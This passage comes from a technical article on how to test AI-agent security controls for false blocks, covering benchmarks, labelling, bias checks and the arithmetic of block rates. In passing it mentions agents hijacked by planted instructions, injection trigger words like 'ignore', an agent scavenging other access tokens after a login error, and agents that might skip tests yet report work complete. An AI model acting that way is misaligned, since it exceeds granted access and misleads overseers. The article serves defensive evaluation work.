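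Partial credit for prompts transfers less well to agent controls. It hardly affected scores in these antivirus rounds because products almost never prompted the user. An agent control may refer most of its test cases to a person, as one configuration of CASCADE did, and its score would then depend largely on whether a prompt earns full, half or no credit. Counting prompts separately from refusals avoids building a guess about the approver's decisions into the score.

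The main difference between these tests and tests of agents is how the cases can be labeled. A laboratory can label a clean file once and run it against every product, because the file is clean for everyone. Whether an agent's action is permitted depends on who requested it and for what task. The same command to send the customer list to an outside address may be routine if a manager asked for the list to go to the company's mailing contractor, but theft if a planted instruction prompted it.

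For the same reason, the usual fix for a false alarm doesn't work for agents. An antivirus vendor can add a wrongly blocked file to a list of known clean files without letting any malware through, but an allow rule for the email command would let through the theft as well as the manager's legitimate request. A tester who replays an agent's logs therefore has to record with each request who made it, what task it served and which approvals were already in place.

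## Choosing and labelling the legitimate requests

The tester first lists requests that the written policy permits and adds others from real use. People then label the requests, and the tester checks whether the labels could be guessed from anything besides the policy.

### From the policy to a list of permitted requests

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores its test cases in a form that other testers could copy. Each request specifies the person, the action, its arguments (such as an amount), the resource, the environment and the purpose. Each test case also includes the policy text and the evidence of permission, such as a delegation or an approval.

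With the policy in this form, the tester can pair every action with every type of requester. Ndebugre (2026) did something similar in *BACGUARD* for a proxy that blocks requests to a web application for records the user has no right to see. To check the policy the proxy had inferred, Ndebugre tried each route into the application as an anonymous visitor, a logged-in stranger, the record's owner and an administrator.

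Indirect permissions are easy to forget. Ndebugre also tried a simple rule that lets only the owner open a record. In a small synthetic test, it blocked three of five legitimate requests because those users had access by other means, such as sharing or delegation. In Kanboard, a project-management program, the rule also blocked a member with whom an administrator had shared a task. A test consisting only of owners opening their own records would have shown no false blocks.

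The system's current behaviour is a poor guide to which requests are legitimate. Seven of the routes Ndebugre checked enforced less than the documented policy required, and one gave ordinary users 1,590 user records. A tester who treated every request that worked as legitimate would have included the request for those records in the benign set.

An organisation that already runs a policy engine can use it to label many requests with almost no effort. Jing and colleagues took 1,594 requests from published examples for two engines, OpenFGA and Cedar, and used the engines' decisions as labels. Such labels are consistent, but they are correct only if the rules match what the organisation intended.

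### Routine work

Users mostly read files, run tests and open their own records, so a control that blocks these requests is unusable however well it handles hard cases. Routine requests are easy to write and quickly expose major faults. In Ndebugre's tests, a standard web firewall blocked 25% of the ordinary requests to one application while stopping only 40% of the attacks.

Legitimate requests that never reach a control can make it look better than it is. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project before its classifier sees them. A sample full of such requests would produce a low false block rate even if the classifier were very poor. The tester should record which component decided each request and report the classifier's rate separately from the whole system's.

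Running the same easy requests many times adds little. For one application, Ndebugre reports 810 benign decisions, which came from 27 requests run 30 times each. The repeats show whether the guard is consistent, but not whether it would block other legitimate requests.

### Near misses and trigger words

A *near miss* is a benign request that the policy permits even though its wording or operation resembles an attack. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests deletion rules with several near misses, including a dry run, a move to the trash and a deletion command quoted inside a note. Near misses show whether a control responds to what a request means or only to a familiar word.

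The best-known set for prompt injection is NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built from words that are typical of attacks. They ranked the words in a collection of injection attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of ordinary prompts, and calculated a difference for each word *w*:

Δr(*w*) = rank among ordinary prompts − rank among attacks

Suppose "ignore" is the 12th most common word in the attacks and the 900th in the ordinary prompts. The difference in rank is 888, which makes "ignore" a strong candidate. A word that is equally common in both collections has a difference of about zero.

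Frequency alone also picks up irrelevant words, so Li and Liu had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter the list. Three people with security expertise then scored the remaining words, and Li and Liu kept the 113 trigger words with an average score above 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. It then checked the prompts for hidden injections, and people reviewed them all. A typical false block would be of a programmer asking whether a warning in some code is safe to ignore.

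In 2024, Li and Liu tested four open-source injection detectors, each of which wrongly flagged at least 40% of these prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through eight newer guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows how many harmless prompts each guard flagged, out of 113 in each column.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
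|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.88%) | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.88%) | 1 (0.88%) | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite made six times as many errors on prompts with three trigger words as on prompts with one. The other guards that made errors also made most of them on prompts with three trigger words, but those differences are one to four prompts and could be due to chance.

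Most of the newer guards look mainly for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, so they are unlikely to flag a prompt for containing an injection-like word. The drop from 40% in 2024 therefore does not show that injection detectors have improved. Lek and colleagues also tested these guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound violent or criminal, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of those prompts, compared with five of the 339 NotInject prompts (1.5%).

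Near misses therefore have to resemble what the control is designed to detect. For an agent control, the tester can go through the block rules and write the closest permitted action for each one. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block pushing code directly to a project's main branch but permit pushing to the branch the agent is working on. They also block the agent from running code copied from outside sources but let it install packages the project already lists. The tester can write several test requests from each exception.

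### Requests from authorised security staff

Security staff make legitimate requests that look like attacks because their work involves doing what attackers do. An engineer may ask an agent to search the company's code for leaked passwords, scan its servers for open ports, or write a fake phishing email for staff training. These near misses are worded like attacks and involve the same operations.

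A test that leaves out legitimate requests because they are awkward, as AV-TEST leaves out password recovery tools, can miss a whole department's false blocks. For example, one default rule in Anthropic's auto mode blocks scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Blocking that search is sensible because the tokens could have been meant for a different task. But a security engineer looking for exposed keys before an attacker finds them would need the agent to run much the same search, and the rule could block that too.

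The tester has to supply evidence that each request is authorized, in the form the real system would use, such as a role record or an approved work order. Writing in the prompt that the request comes from the security team is not enough, since an attacker can write the same thing. BACGUARD similarly looks up ownership in the application's database instead of relying on a user's claim of "I own this" in a request.

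Some controls have no access to records showing whether a request is authorised. If such a control blocks a permitted scan, the block is still false, but a better classifier wouldn't prevent it. The organisation would need to give the control that information or provide a separate route for security work.

These requests also test whether the guard model is willing to discuss attacks. BACGUARD treats a refusal by one of its language-model agents as suspicious, so a model that declined to analyse a port scan could cause the scan to be blocked without judging whether it was authorised. Each security request should have a forbidden counterpart, such as the same scan aimed at a supplier's server, so that a control can't score well by trusting anything labelled security work.

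### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two requests that differ only in the fact that makes one permitted and the other forbidden. Near misses show whether a control blocks legitimate requests, but a control that allows everything passes them all. To pass a matched pair, a control has to allow one request and block the other, so it has to detect the fact that separates them.

Jing and colleagues applied this idea in a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same operation, with identical arguments, in two contexts where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden, changing only the evidence of permission. For instance, a refund is permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager revokes it. The two permitted cases often rest on different grounds, such as a current grant and an accepted handover, so the results can show that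 a guard recognises one kind of authority but not another.

The test set has 40 scenarios, which give 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests. When a guard allowed a request, the researchers ran the operation in a local environment and checked the result. They also had Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, judge the same requests in four ways. The number of correct decisions in the table is calculated from their counts.

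| How the model gave its decision | Permitted requests that ran (of 80) | Forbidden requests that ran (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 160) | Scenarios with all four correct (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 60 | 5 | 135 (84%) | 22 (55%) |
| Decision with written findings | 10 | 0 | 32 (20%) | 0 |
| Yes or no, through NeMo Guardrails | 80 | 43 | 116 (73%) | 11 (28%) |
| Written findings in an enforced format | 71 | 0 | 151 (94%) | 34 (85%) |

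Luck or bias is least likely to produce a good score in the last column. A guard that allowed everything would get 80 of the 160 decisions right but none of the 40 scenarios. The yes-or-no version allowed every permitted request, so it would have ranked first in a test of only benign requests, but it handled only 11 scenarios correctly.

The second row shows why a tester should record the reason for each block. The software could not read 125 of the model's 160 answers because they were malformed, and each unreadable answer stopped the operation. Of the 70 permitted requests that failed to run, 67 failed for this reason, and the model had judged only three to be forbidden. Enforcing the output format fixed the fault without adding any information about permissions.

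Tracking individual requests also shows losses that don't appear in the total. The number of permitted requests that ran rose from 60 in the first version to 71 in the last, but two that had run in the first version no longer did, while 13 others now ran. One of the two was a $75 refund by an employee whose current delegation allowed refunds of up to $100. The last version might therefore be worse for a shop that depends on such refunds.

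Two other guards got all 160 decisions right, so this test can no longer distinguish between the best guards. The policy-engine requests were harder. They include 24 pairs in which the same question under the same policy has different correct answers, depending on who holds which role or owns which record. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69.4% of the 1,215 engine requests in the test set but got both requests right in only four of the 24 pairs. The larger Qwen3.5-27B got both right in 23. These pairs came from existing examples, and the two requests in a pair sometimes differ in several ways, so a mistake is harder to trace to one fact.

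Estimating how often a control would interrupt ordinary work requires a sample of ordinary work. Matched pairs do not provide one, because half of the requests are forbidden by design and the rest are chosen for difficulty.

### Recorded traffic

Real users do things that test authors don't think of. Ndebugre tested the BACGUARD proxy with three kinds of benign session: a hand-written set of legitimate actions, a replayed session from a practice web shop called Juice Shop, and a scripted session in a real browser. The proxy's two main versions blocked nothing in any of them.

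The browser session did reach parts of the application that the hand-written set had missed. A web page often requests data in the background, and a strict guard might block one of those requests and break the page. The guard blocked none of them here, so the session widened coverage without finding a new false block. Ndebugre does not list the additional addresses.

A script chose the actions in the browser. Scripts also generated a larger set of 1,732 benign requests, and the proxy again blocked none of them. Ndebugre acknowledges that only production traffic would show how the proxy handles rare legitimate requests. For example, a script is unlikely to include someone sharing a record with a colleague an hour before leaving the company.

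Recorded traffic also has gaps. If a control was already in place during the recording, users may have stopped asking for things it always blocked. When auto mode blocks an action, for example, it tells the agent to look for a safer way, so the log fills up with the alternatives. A cleaner method is to record traffic while the new control makes decisions without enforcing them, provided something else protects the system.

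Privacy concerns can prevent testers from using any recorded traffic. Beno could not use customers' tool calls, so he generated 2,643 synthetic ones, with target sizes taken from his own agent sessions. Of the synthetic calls, 75% were smaller than one kilobyte, against a target of 55%. A tester who must use synthetic calls can still compare them with simple statistics from real use, such as length and the mix of tools, and correct the largest differences.

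### Why auto mode can have two very different error rates

Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5%, and rechecking the flagged calls removed most of those errors. Auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 actions (19.8%) on deliberately ambiguous tasks in AmPermBench, a stress test by Ji and colleagues (2026).

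Both figures can be right because they describe different requests. Suppose auto mode blocks 19.8% of legitimate but ambiguous actions and 0.2% of all other legitimate actions. If one legitimate action in a hundred is ambiguous, the overall rate is 0.01 × 19.8% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.4%. The figures would also be consistent if the classifier never blocked an unambiguous action and about 2% of Anthropic's traffic was as ambiguous as AmPermBench's tasks.

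Vague instructions also make the labels less certain. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of its examples of an action that should be blocked is deleting remote branches after a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Another labeller might decide that the user obviously meant those branches and count the block as false. Some of the measured errors on ambiguous tasks may therefore be disagreements about the policy.

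Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls were benign, so its figure also has a labelling problem. The 0.4% rate represents about 40 false blocks, so a few dozen wrong labels could change it substantially.

Results for other guards also depend on which requests are chosen. GPT-OSS Safeguard, a guard model from OpenAI that judges requests against a supplied policy, allowed every permitted request in the scenarios written by Jing and colleagues, but denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests from the policy engines. In one case, it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted. The policy gave submitters editing rights and editors viewing rights, but the guard did not combine the two rules.

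| Control | Legitimate requests tested | Wrongly stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks in AmPermBench | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 requests with written evidence of permission | 0% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 767 requests from policy-engine examples | 22.7% |
| WildGuard | 339 prompts with injection trigger words | 1.5% |
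| WildGuard | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 23.0% |

A tester who wants to predict daily disruption should use the false-block rate from recorded traffic. The rates from near misses and ambiguous tasks are for finding faults, and averaging them with the recorded-traffic rate gives a number that doesn't reflect anyone's actual use. It is better to report a separate rate for each kind of request and describe where the requests came from.

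### Who decides the label

The owner of the system should decide what the policy means, and people who did not build the control should apply that policy to the test cases. These labellers need to see the evidence about whether each request is permitted, but not the control's decision, which could influence them. If the right answer depends on a user's preferences, as in Chen and colleagues' test, they need to see those too.

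Jing and colleagues had three people with experience in security and access control label all 200 contexts independently, using a shared guideline. The labellers saw the same policy, request and evidence as the guards. All three agreed on 186 contexts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.91.

That is high, probably in part because the annotators shared a profession and saw the four contexts of a scenario together, which makes the differences easy to spot. Jing and colleagues note that people in medicine, law or finance might read some of the policies differently.

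The annotators settled the remaining 14 contexts by discussion, starting from the majority view. They overturned the majority in three of them, so a simple vote would have left three labels that the group later considered wrong. As a further check, the researchers translated the policies into formal rules and ran them through two separately written programs, which reproduced 198 of the 200 labels.

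They could not settle the other two cases. In one, someone had withdrawn an audit approval but a separate marketing approval was still active, and the text did not make clear whether the person who gave the marketing approval had the authority to do so. Jing and colleagues kept both cases labelled as permitted and also reported the results without them. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

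A dispute like this usually means that the policy has a gap, so the tester first asks the policy's owner. If the owner settles the point, the tester adds the ruling to the policy and rechecks every similar case. If the owner rules that a person should decide each time, the case stays in the test as one that the control should refer to a person. Dropping a case makes sense only when nobody can say what the right answer is.

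Testers should decide which cases to drop before they see how the control handled them. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss embarrassing false blocks as ambiguous. They should also report how many cases they dropped, because the remaining ones are easier than the full set. Beno, for example, set aside 1.5% of the labels in his main test because the evidence was missing or the case fell outside the rule. Lek and colleagues used only the prompts that PHTest's annotators had marked as harmless and left out the controversial ones, so the 23% for WildGuard comes from the clearer cases.

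Language models can label far more cases than people can, but their mistakes may make the control look better than it is. Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B label the 200 contexts as a cross-check, and it disagreed with the experts on 17 of the 196 for which it gave a usable answer. In 16 of the 17, it marked a permitted request as forbidden. If those labels had been used, the 16 requests would have counted as forbidden instead of benign, and a guard that wrongly blocked them would have been scored as correct.

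In Beno, GPT-6 wrote the cases and the first labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the cases again without seeing the first set. The two models agreed on 99.9% of individual labels before resolving their differences. This shows that both models applied the written rules in the same way. It is weaker evidence that a person would agree with the labels, because human review before the test covered only the cases used in development.

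### When the control has not seen the labellers' rules

Labellers usually work from a detailed guide, while the control may get only a one-sentence rule. Some false blocks therefore occur because the control was not given the full policy.

Beno measured how much this can matter by testing *decision models*, which take a description of an action and a list of questions and return a probability for each question without writing any text. The models judged whether a proposed action broke any of 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Each rule was a single sentence in one condition, and in the other it also came with examples of what it did and didn't cover.

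The main test set contained 252 clean actions, which broke none of the 23 rules. With the short rules, a model called Jev 1.14 raised at least one false alarm on 77 of them (30.6%), compared with 12 (4.8%) with examples and counterexamples. The share of hazards it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, so the model did not reduce false alarms by being more lenient. Since some rules block an action and others ask the user for approval, the false alarms include both false blocks and unnecessary approval requests.

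The large number of rules explains why the short versions did so badly. Jev 1.14 wrongly applied an individual rule only 2.49% of the time, but it checked every action against all 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt the action. Reporting the error rate per rule would have understated the disruption by a factor of about twelve.

The added text reduced interruptions for 22 of the 23 models compared. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the interruption rate rose from 11.9% to 16.3%. On 60 clean actions from scenarios that Beno added later, Jev 1.14's interruptions fell from 15 to 4.

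The effect on a deployed system may be smaller. The labels and the examples came from the same rulebook, so the models could learn from the examples how the labellers applied the rules. Beno acknowledges that some of the earlier misses may have been defensible readings of the short rules, and the same could be true of some false alarms. All the actions were synthetic. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells the kind of policy engine he tested, and the results influenced the models and default rules it uses. He has released the cases and the rule texts, so others can repeat the comparison.

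Despite these reservations, the experiment suggests an inexpensive check. Before concluding that a control is too strict, the tester can give it the labellers' guide and rerun the test. Whoever writes the guide's examples should not see the test cases, or the control will receive the answers along with the policy. Beno had two language models write the examples without access to the cases or the results.

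### Looking for shortcuts in the finished set

Even after the labels are settled, the texts may contain cues unrelated to the policy that reveal the label. In the corpus for testing CASCADE, the layered defence described earlier, texts came in fixed *wrappers* (standard text around the part that mattered), and the label could be inferred from the wrapper. Wrapping the same benign text cut the share flagged from 21.2% to 3.2%. A tester who used only the wrapped versions would have reported less than a sixth of the false alarms that the plain text produced.

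When benign and hostile requests come from different sources, a detector can easily tell them apart by features that have nothing to do with hostility. If all the benign emails begin with "Dear colleague" and none of the attacks do, a detector can score perfectly by checking for those two words. The test then doesn't measure how often the detector would block legitimate emails that begin differently.

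To check whether the wrapper reveals the label, the tester can remove the content of every request and train a basic classifier to guess the label from the wrapper alone. The classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common label. About 70% of CASCADE's test texts were malicious, so that guess would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an evenly divided set. A clearly higher score means that the wrapper reveals the label. The same method works for other features that should be irrelevant, such as length, language, file type or tool name.

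The remedy is to put benign and hostile content in the same range of wrappers and then repeat the baseline. Running some of the benign requests in several wrappers also helps, since a control that changes its decision is reacting to the wrapper. When part of the set is used to tune the control, all requests made from one template should be kept together, either in the tuning part or in the test part. Beno did this by grouping his cases into 106 families and assigning each family to either development or testing.

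In matched groups like those in AuthorizationPairs, every operation appears equally often with and without permission, so a baseline that reads only the operation can't exceed 50% accuracy. The evidence could still contain a superficial cue, for example if forbidden contexts were always longer, so it needs a separate check.

A control can also rely on shortcuts of its own, such as treating certain words as signs of an attack, even when the test set is sound. Li and Liu looked for such words by feeding their detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts from combinations of those words and added them to the training data.

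Lek and colleagues had guards judge each of 250 safe replies twice, once after a harmless question and once after a harmful one. The question should have made no difference, but Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts was 42.4 percentage points higher after the harmful questions. A guard with this bias could block a polite refusal because of the question that came before it. To detect this, the benign set needs safe replies to harmful questions as well as to ordinary ones.

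## Counting false blocks and stating the uncertainty

Once every request has a label, the tester can count the legitimate requests that the control refused. The same test can give very different false-block rates, depending on whether the tester counts calls, tasks or sessions, and whether they divide by all legitimate requests or by all refusals.

### One call, one task or one session

A *call* is one use of a tool, such as reading a file. A *task* is everything the agent does to carry out one instruction, and a *session* is a stretch of work that may include several tasks. The false-block rate per call is most useful to an engineer adjusting the control, who can look for the cause of each wrong decision. The rate per task matters more to users, because one wrong refusal can spoil a task even if the control made thirty correct decisions in it.

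The choice of unit can also change how large an improvement looks. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested a control that works from a plan, called an *intent graph*. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes down which tools the task needs, any argument values the request fixes, and any order the calls must follow. Ordinary code then blocks a call if its tool is missing from the plan or comes too early, and flags a call for review if an argument is unexpected.

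Shavit replayed recorded runs of an older GPT-4o-based agent on 76 test tasks that contained no attack. The original audit interrupted many of them, so he made two changes. The first let calls that only read the user's own data, such as mail or calendar entries, pass unchecked. The second sent calls that were still flagged to a reasoning model, which could overrule the audit. The counts below are calculated from his percentages. "Flagged" includes blocked calls.

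| Version of the audit | Calls flagged (of 275) | Tasks with a flagged call (of 76) | Tasks with a blocked call (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 (26.5%) | 31 (40.8%) | 25 (32.9%) |
| Reads of the user's own data pass unchecked | 41 (14.9%) | 25 (32.9%) | 19 (25.0%) |
| Reasoning model added | 30 (10.9%) | 21 (27.6%) | 15 (19.7%) |

Together, the changes cut the number of flagged calls by 59% but the number of tasks with a flagged call by only 32%. The final audit flags about one call in nine but interrupts more than a quarter of tasks. Reporting only the rate per call would make the improvement look almost twice as large as it was for users and would understate how often the audit interrupts their tasks. In the replay, the estimated attack success rate stayed at 3.0%.

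These are not quite false block rates as defined here. Shavit counted every call in an attack-free run as benign. But the agent failed about a third of the test tasks even without a control, so some of the flagged calls may have been mistakes that the user's request did not justify.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a control wrongly blocks each legitimate call with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. A task with *k* legitimate calls then avoids a false block with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the share of tasks with at least one false block is:

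1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% per call, about 4% of 10-call tasks and 55% of 200-call tasks would have at least one false block. To keep that share below 5% for 200-call tasks, the rate would have to be under 0.026% per call, or about one call in 3,900.

Errors are rarely independent, because a control that gets one call wrong in a task is likely to get similar calls in that task wrong. Shavit's tasks had an average of 3.6 calls. If flags had fallen at random on 26.5% of calls, about two-thirds of tasks of that length would have had at least one flagged call. The actual share was 40.8%, because the 73 flags were concentrated in 31 tasks.

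Such clustering does not change the average number of errors. At 0.4% per call, 200-call tasks average 0.8 false blocks each. If every affected task had four, only 20% of tasks would be affected. The formula is therefore useful as a rough warning, but a tester with data on complete tasks should count the affected ones directly.

The calculation also depends on which calls the rate covers. If the 0.4% rate applied only to calls that reach auto mode's classifier, and half the calls in a 200-call task skipped it, the share of affected tasks would be 33% instead of 55%.

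### What the agent does after a denial

If a control wrongly blocks the command that runs a project's tests, the agent might retry it in a slightly different form, find another command that the control allows, or give up.

An agent's reaction to a false block can change the number of false blocks counted. In one task, the agent might switch to another command after a single false block and finish the work. In a second task, it might try three versions of a command, have each one falsely blocked and stop. The tester would then count four false blocks, two affected tasks and one unfinished task. All three numbers are correct, but four would overstate the number of separate misjudgements if the three blocks in the second task had the same cause. The tester can record the first false block in each task separately from any that follow.

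A false block can harm a task even when the agent finishes it. The agent might skip the tests and report that the change is complete, or use a route that the policy forbids. The tester therefore has to check what the agent did after the block as well as whether it finished.

Claude Code's auto mode gives the agent a reason for each denial and tells it to find a safer way, so the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block, according to Anthropic. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. Without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

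If errors were independent and affected 0.4% of calls, false blocks would almost never trigger this fallback. The chance that any three given calls would all be wrongly blocked is about one in 16 million, and 20 false blocks would take an average of 5,000 calls. But an agent that retries a misjudged action may get the same wrong answer three times within a minute. If the agent is unattended, the work in that session is lost. Testers should therefore report how many benign sessions reach the fallback, because that number can't be calculated from the rate per call.

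A replay of recorded calls cannot show how an agent responds to a block, because the recorded agent never received the refusal. Shavit acknowledges that his replay counts a task as failed when a live agent might have found another way to complete it. The replay also assumes that a hijacked agent would not find a way around a block, so it may overstate security. He built a system for live tests, but in a pilot without the audit, a newer agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. Because there were no successful attacks to prevent, he did not run the audited version. Running it live on the benign tasks would still have shown how often the agent recovered from a false block.

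### The verdict and its effect

Counting a control's decisions can give very different results from measuring the effects of those decisions. Gao and colleagues tested RuntimeTickets, a gate that checks everything an agent tries to send over the network. Before each task, a language model uses the task's instructions to write a "ticket" specifying who should receive the result, what it should contain and how much the agent may send. Ordinary code then enforces the ticket.

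Across all benign and malicious runs, the gate refused 1,473 requests. Of these, 798 were addressed to destinations that the organisation had never approved, and 395 carried content that failed the check for a valid result. The total includes refusals in benign runs, but it doesn't show whether the gate prevented any legitimate work.

Two other measures address that question. The *overkill rate* is the share of benign runs in which the gate refused a correctly formatted result addressed to the right recipient and never let such a result through. The *delivery rate* is the share of benign runs in which a valid result arrived. If the agent produced a malformed report and the gate correctly refused it, the run counts as a failed delivery but not as overkill.

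RuntimeTickets had an overkill rate of 0% and a delivery rate of 68.4%, compared with a delivery rate of 66.7% without any gate. About a third of the benign runs therefore failed to deliver for reasons unrelated to the control. A tester who had run the agent only with the gate might have blamed the gate for those failures.

Ranking controls by delivery rate alone can put them in the wrong order. Gao and colleagues' fixed list of permitted destinations, which also limited the total number of sends, blocked the legitimate result in two benign runs, an overkill rate of 5.7%. Yet it had the highest delivery rate across benign and malicious runs combined: 76.7%, compared with 71.1% for RuntimeTickets and 67.1% with no gate. Refusing network requests is unlikely to make an agent better at its work, so the differences probably come mostly from variation between runs.

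### What task completion measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the measures of task completion that many later studies use. It gives an agent tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems, then uses ordinary code to check the agent's answer and the final state of the system. *Benign utility* is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

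These measures are still in use. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of an agent's tools and reports attack success and task utility on AgentDojo. The relevant comparison for false blocks is benign utility with and without the control. Utility under attack is less suitable because the agent may fail a task by following the planted instruction, even if the control blocked nothing.

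A single completion figure mixes false blocks with the agent's own failures. In 2024, the best agents that Debenedetti and colleagues tested completed less than 66% of the tasks with no attack or defence in place. Newer models are more capable but can fail for other reasons. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details. The researchers reduced this inaction by telling the model it had enough information to act. With the original instructions, no attack succeeded, so an added control could have looked effective when the agent was just doing little.

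Comparing runs with and without the control removes some of these failures from the result, but the comparison can still mislead. Shavit recalculated the published results for four AgentDojo defences on his 76 test tasks. The agent completed 51 tasks with no defence and 32 with a classifier that looks for injections. Since these runs contained no injections, false alarms probably caused most of the 19-task loss. Repeating the user's request raised the number of completed tasks to 63. If a tester combined that technique with a control that reduced the number by ten, the agent might still complete more tasks than it did with no defence, and the tester would not see the false blocks in the totals.

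The difference in completion also misses every false block in a task that the agent would have failed anyway, or from which it recovers. If these events are independent, the expected loss is:

loss in completion = *u* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

Here *u* is the share of tasks the agent completes without the control, *b* is the share in which the control makes a false block, and *r* is the share of those tasks in which the agent recovers. With *u* at 67%, *b* at 20% and *r* at 50%, completion falls by only 6.7 percentage points, even though the control makes a false block in one task in five.

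Recovery may also explain why two similar controls had different results in Shavit's comparison. In one of the AgentDojo defences, a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. The agent completed 53 tasks (69.7%) with this defence in live runs. Shavit's own list of permitted tools works in much the same way, but its completion rate in his replay was only 60.1%. The live agent could adapt to the tools it had, whereas the replay counted every task with a block as a failure.

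A better test runs each task several times with and without the control, and records false blocks and whether the agent completes the task. The tester can then look for tasks that the agent usually completes without the control but fails after a false block. These tasks provide the clearest evidence that the control caused the failure.

### Dividing by refusals instead of requests

Instead of a false block rate, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, report a *wrong-block ratio*, which divides wrong refusals by all refusals:

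wrong-block ratio = benign requests denied ÷ (benign requests denied + malicious requests denied)

The false discovery rate is the share of a control's blocks that were mistakes. It can rise even when the control makes fewer false blocks. Fu and colleagues inserted one malicious tool call into each of 1,200 coding runs and had language models review the calls. With the simplest form of insertion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro denied 207 benign calls and 773 malicious ones, a false discovery rate of 21.1%. With a better-disguised form, it denied fewer benign calls (158), but the rate rose to 24.0% because it also denied fewer malicious calls (501).

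The ratio also depends on how common attacks are. Another reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, denied 74 benign calls and 745 malicious ones, so 9.0% of its denials were false blocks. But every run contained an attack. If only one run in a hundred had contained one, it would have denied about seven malicious calls, and about 91% of its denials would have been false blocks even if it had denied no additional benign calls.

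Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. Let *f* be the false block rate, *d* the share of hostile requests that the control blocks, and *h* the share of all requests that are hostile. Out of all requests, the control wrongly blocks a share *f*(1 − *h*) and correctly blocks a share *dh*. The probability that a blocked request was benign is therefore:

P(benign | blocked) = *f*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *h*) + *dh*]

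The table applies this formula to two mixes of requests, using one control with a 1% false block rate and a 90% detection rate.

| Requests | Benign blocked | Hostile blocked | False block rate | Wrong-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 benign, 1,000 hostile | 10 | 900 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 benign, 10 hostile | 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 99.1% |

The control is the same in both rows. A test with equal numbers of benign and hostile requests can therefore make a control's refusals look highly reliable, even if nearly all of them would be wrong in ordinary use. For half the refusals in the second row to be correct, the false block rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

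*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson's later journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls the probability that an alarm signals a real intrusion the "Bayesian detection rate". The equivalent for a control is the probability that a refusal is correct, and the wrong-block ratio is one minus that probability.

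The ratio helps people who investigate refusals estimate how many in their log are likely to be mistakes. For that purpose, the tester should calculate it for the mix of requests that the deployed system receives. It is a poor way to compare controls tested on different mixes. The false block rate, by contrast, does not depend on the number of attacks, as long as the benign requests are of the same kinds and the control evaluates each request separately.

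### How much a result of zero can prove

A test that finds no false blocks does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false block in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Parallax's default setting blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, so its true false-block rate on similar actions could be as high as about 6%. For BACGUARD, a web proxy that blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 0.17%.

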